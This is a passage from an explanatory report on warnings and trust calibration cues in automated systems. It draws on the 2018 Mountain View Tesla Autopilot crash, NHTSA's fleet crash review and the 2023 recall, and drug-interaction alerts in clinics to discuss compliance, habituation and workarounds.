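or B is more than four minutes. Below one minute, the user is better off with no prompts at all. Even a detector that is wrong half the time is therefore the best choice when errors are moderately costly, while prompting everyone makes sense when they are very costly.

This comparison leaves out the harm prompts can do to people who were right to trust the system. If each needless prompt also loses half a minute on average by leading people to reject correct advice, the point at which prompting everyone becomes better than the detector rises from 4 minutes to 7.5. Highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done this kind of harm, since people who saw it accepted less of the correct advice.

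A detector is less worthwhile when prompts take little time. A disclaimer takes a second or two to read, so hiding it from people who don't need it saves little, unless constant repetition makes people stop reading it. A pause or a set of questions about a plan takes much longer, so showing it only when needed could save the most time.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using strong forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that they will substantially improve the decision. The model would take account of the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. The system wouldn't have to track a user's trust from moment to moment, but it would need good estimates of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

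None of the three main experiments here compared giving a prompt on every decision with giving the same prompt only when a detector finds over-trust, so they don't show how much a detector would add.

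## Warnings in cars and clinics

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session, so they can't show how people respond to the same warning over months. Drivers and doctors have lived with automated warnings for years. They may comply with a warning, habituate to it (respond less as it repeats), or find a workaround that stops it without doing what its designers wanted.

A car may warn a driver because her hands are off the wheel or her eyes are off the road, and a clinic's software may warn a doctor because two drugs interact. Misplaced trust doesn't trigger these warnings, so they are not trust calibration cues. A driver who lets go of the wheel to open a bottle of water may have an accurate view of what the car can do. The evidence is therefore about how people respond to warnings in everyday use, and only indirectly about whether a cue would correct their trust.

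### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the paved area between a highway and an exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, and the driver died. The car was using Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that follows the vehicle ahead. Autopilot only partly automates driving, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

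The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). It found that Autopilot steered the car into the area because of the system's limitations, and that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver.

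That monitoring depended on steering force. If the car detected no light turning force on the wheel for long enough, it began a series of warnings. The delay varied with speed, road type and other conditions. In the conditions before the crash, the sequence would have been:

| Time without detected steering force | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | flashed a light and displayed a message to apply light force to the wheel |
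| 3 minutes 15 seconds | sounded a first warning |
| 3 minutes 25 seconds | sounded a second warning |
| 3 minutes 30 seconds | sounded a continuous chime, turned on the hazard lights and slowed to a stop |

Steering force is a poor measure of attention. The system may warn a driver who is watching the road with her hands resting lightly on the wheel, and fail to warn one who is holding it firmly while reading her phone. Drivers could also reset the timer by using the turn signal or pressing a button on the wheel, which put off the warning without requiring them to look up.

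On the day of the crash, the car gave two visual warnings during the last continuous stretch of Autopilot, and one escalated to an audible warning. Neither escalated further, so the driver presumably touched the wheel or a control. He got no warnings in the final 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. In the last minute, the car detected no steering force 43% of the time. The driver seems to have complied with the warnings, but they didn't keep his attention on the road.

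A three-minute timer will rarely go off when it matters. Suppose a hazard comes into view at a random moment during the first three minutes that a driver's hands are off the wheel, and she has ten seconds to react. The chance that the first warning comes in those ten seconds is

10 / 180 = 6%

With a 30-second timer and a hazard at a random moment in that interval, the chance would be 33%. But a driver who kept her hands off the wheel and nudged it at each warning would get 120 warnings an hour instead of 20, and would probably learn to nudge it without thinking. After the crash, Tesla made the warnings come sooner.

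### A driver who knew about the fault

The driver had plenty of information about Autopilot's limits. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about them. Before first using automatic steering, drivers had to acknowledge a warning not to use it where lane markings were faded or ambiguous. A reminder to keep their hands on the wheel appeared every time they turned Autopilot on. When NTSB investigators drove through the site four days later, one of the lines bordering the paved area was worn and faded.

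He also knew about the fault from experience. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the same area many times. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data showed two similar incidents on his commute. Both times, his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

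*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* argues that people tend to assume a machine is perfect until they see it make an error. This driver had seen the error and complained about it, but he still relied on Autopilot at the same place. If asked that morning whether it could be trusted at that exit, he would probably have said no, so the problem seems to be that he didn't act on what he knew, more than that he misunderstood the system.

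A cue might have helped when Autopilot momentarily lost track of the lane lines as it steered left, but the car gave no hands-off warning then. The driver's hands were off the wheel while the automation was failing, which is close to the condition Okamura and Yamada tried to detect in the drone experiments. The steering began about six seconds before the impact. That may have been enough time, but he would have had to look up from his phone and work out what was wrong, which takes longer than correcting the steering with his hands already on the wheel. Such a cue would also produce many false alarms if Autopilot often loses the lane lines briefly without doing anything dangerous.

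### Crashes across the fleet

A single crash can't show whether the driver was unusual. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes its review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use during the crash or shortly before it. NHTSA excluded 377 for reasons such as inadequate data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

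For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 incidents with data on how the driver responded, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

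The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged and crashed anyway. This problem differs from habituation, in which a driver ignores the warning and the car still detects that she isn't complying. More frequent or louder hands-off warnings wouldn't do much to help a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, because she is already complying.

The design of Autopilot's steering may have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its automatic steering if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In 55 crashes NHTSA examined in detail, Tesla drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Drivers had to apply light force to the same wheel to respond to the hands-off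 warning, so some may have switched off the steering while trying to comply, but NHTSA doesn't report how often a warning came first.

NHTSA's review doesn't show how well the warnings worked overall. Attentive drivers avoid many crashes, so a sample of crashes overrepresents inattentive drivers. The sample also leaves out journeys on which a warning made a driver look up in time. Crash rates would be more informative, but Tesla received data mainly from crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, and only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 involved airbag deployments. NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened instead of simply comparing Tesla's crash rate with those of other manufacturers.

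### The remedy of December 2023

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to change Autopilot's software. It told NHTSA that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it disagreed with the agency's findings, as Electrek reported in *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). NHTSA lists five changes in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

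- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever, and that switches off the cruise control too if they accidentally override the steering
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
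- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in two models

The suspension adds a penalty for ignoring the warnings. In the cost-benefit account of checking, this gives the driver a stronger reason to heed them without changing her estimate of Autopilot's reliability. Evidence from company fleets suggests that penalties can matter. According to data that the NTSB cites from an employers' road-safety network, companies that took strong action against employees who broke phone rules had considerably fewer crashes than companies that only gave warnings. This is only a correlation, and strict companies may also be more careful in other ways. A driver who fears losing Autopilot for a week has a reason to satisfy the monitoring system, but that makes her safer only if the system measures attention well.

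NHTSA soon doubted whether the remedy was enough. By May 2024, it had identified 20 crashes of cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, so covering the camera might be a workaround. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

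An optional safety feature may reach few of the people who need it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, in which only about one in five iPhone owners had set the feature that silences calls and messages during driving to turn on automatically. The NTSB recommended that phone makers disable distracting functions by default when a vehicle is moving. Such a default doesn't depend on the driver noticing a warning or judging her own attention correctly.

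We can't tell from twenty crashes whether the remedy worked without also knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the new software. With these figures, it could compare the two groups in the same weeks, which is better than comparing one year with the next, because traffic and weather change and Tesla released other safety updates around the same time. The comparison might still be inconclusive. If, for example, cars with the remedy had 20 crashes in 400 million miles on Autopilot and cars without it had 12 in 200 million, the crash rate would be 17% lower with the remedy, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% lower to 71% higher.

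Almost no cars without the update remain for such a comparison. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles as updated, or 98.8%. Any estimate has to come from the period when Tesla was still sending out the update, and drivers whose cars got it early may have differed from other drivers.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened the inquiry into the remedy. The inquiry was apparently still open two years later, according to *NHTSA Investigations*, a list on the website RecallCheck.

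NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of hands-off warnings before and after the remedy, but a change in that number would not show whether drivers were paying more attention. Warnings could fall because drivers were more attentive or because they had learned to nudge the wheel just before the timer ran out, and could rise because of worse driving or just a stricter timer. To find out whether drivers are watching the road, researchers would have to measure where they look or how quickly they respond to hazards.

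### Warnings about the car's own limits

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also has to warn drivers when poor visibility impairs its cameras. This warning depends on the state of the car, not on what the driver is doing. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts drivers in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was examining nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of them.

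A visibility warning is closer to a reliability display than a hands-off warning is, because it signals to the driver that the system is performing worse. But like a confidence display, it doesn't help if the software fails to detect that fog has hidden a stopped car.

Neither kind of warning can detect misplaced trust on its own. A hands-off warning depends mainly on what the driver is doing. A visibility warning depends only on the conditions the car is in, so even an attentive driver who has already slowed down for fog would get one. A trust calibration cue would take both into account. For example, a car could let a driver keep her hands off the wheel for a minute on a clear road but for only five seconds when the lane lines are faint. She would get few needless warnings in good conditions and an early one when she shouldn't rely on the car.

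### Alerts about risky prescriptions

In clinics, the software usually checks a person's decision instead of making one for the person to supervise. A doctor enters a prescription, and an alert appears if it matches a rule, such as one for drug interactions or for allergies in the patient's record. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. She may have prescribed without any automated advice, so the alert doesn't show whether she trusts software too much. If she overrides a correct alert, the error is under-reliance.

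Such an alert has an advantage over the explanations that failed to protect clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, because it would appear even if the doctor hadn't noticed anything wrong with a model's suggestion.

Doctors often override drug alerts, but a high override rate could be good or bad. An override may be reasonable if the patient has taken the combination safely for years, or if the doctor has already considered the risk. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a month, ten about serious dangers and 90 needless, and overrides more of them as the months pass. The figures below are invented.

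| | Serious alerts heeded (of 10) | Needless alerts heeded (of 90) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 9 | 45 | 46% | 1.28 |
| Sixth month, if she has learned which alerts matter | 9 | 9 | 82% | 2.56 |
| Sixth month, if she has habituated to all of them | 2 | 16 | 82% | 0.08 |

The doctor's override rate rises from 46% to 82% in both cases, but in one she has become much better at telling serious alerts from needless ones, and in the other she has almost stopped telling them apart. A hospital that recorded only overrides couldn't tell which had happened. It would need other clinicians to judge which alerts were serious, preferably without knowing how the doctor responded.

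A hospital could test for habituation by randomly assigning some doctors to see an alert every time they renew the same prescription, and others to see it only the first time. If repetition dulls doctors' responses, the first group should respond less to new, serious alerts. Counting overrides over time can't show whether repetition is the cause, because doctors may override more alerts later for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or a change in the rules.

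### A field trial of trust cues

Drivers and doctors could habituate to a trust calibration cue in the same way. The verbal cue in the drone experiments appeared a few times in one session, and its novelty may have made it more effective. A driver who saw "This choice might not be a good idea" every week for a year might read it less carefully, or learn to dismiss it without reading it.

Wischnewski and colleagues' review found no field studies. The main experiments on cues and adaptive explanations used artificial tasks, so they can't substitute for field studies.

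A car company would be well placed to run a trial because it can send different software to different cars. The NTSB notes that one Tesla update reached 99.8% of the company's US cars in about a year. A trial could randomly assign drivers to three groups. The first would get ordinary hands-off warnings, and the second would get a cue only when their hands are off and the automation is uncertain. The third would get as many warnings as the second, but at moments unrelated to the automation's uncertainty. Researchers could measure how quickly drivers in each group looked up and took over when the automation began to fail, both in the first week and after six months. If the cue's advantage over the third group's warnings shrank over that time, habituation would be a likely reason.
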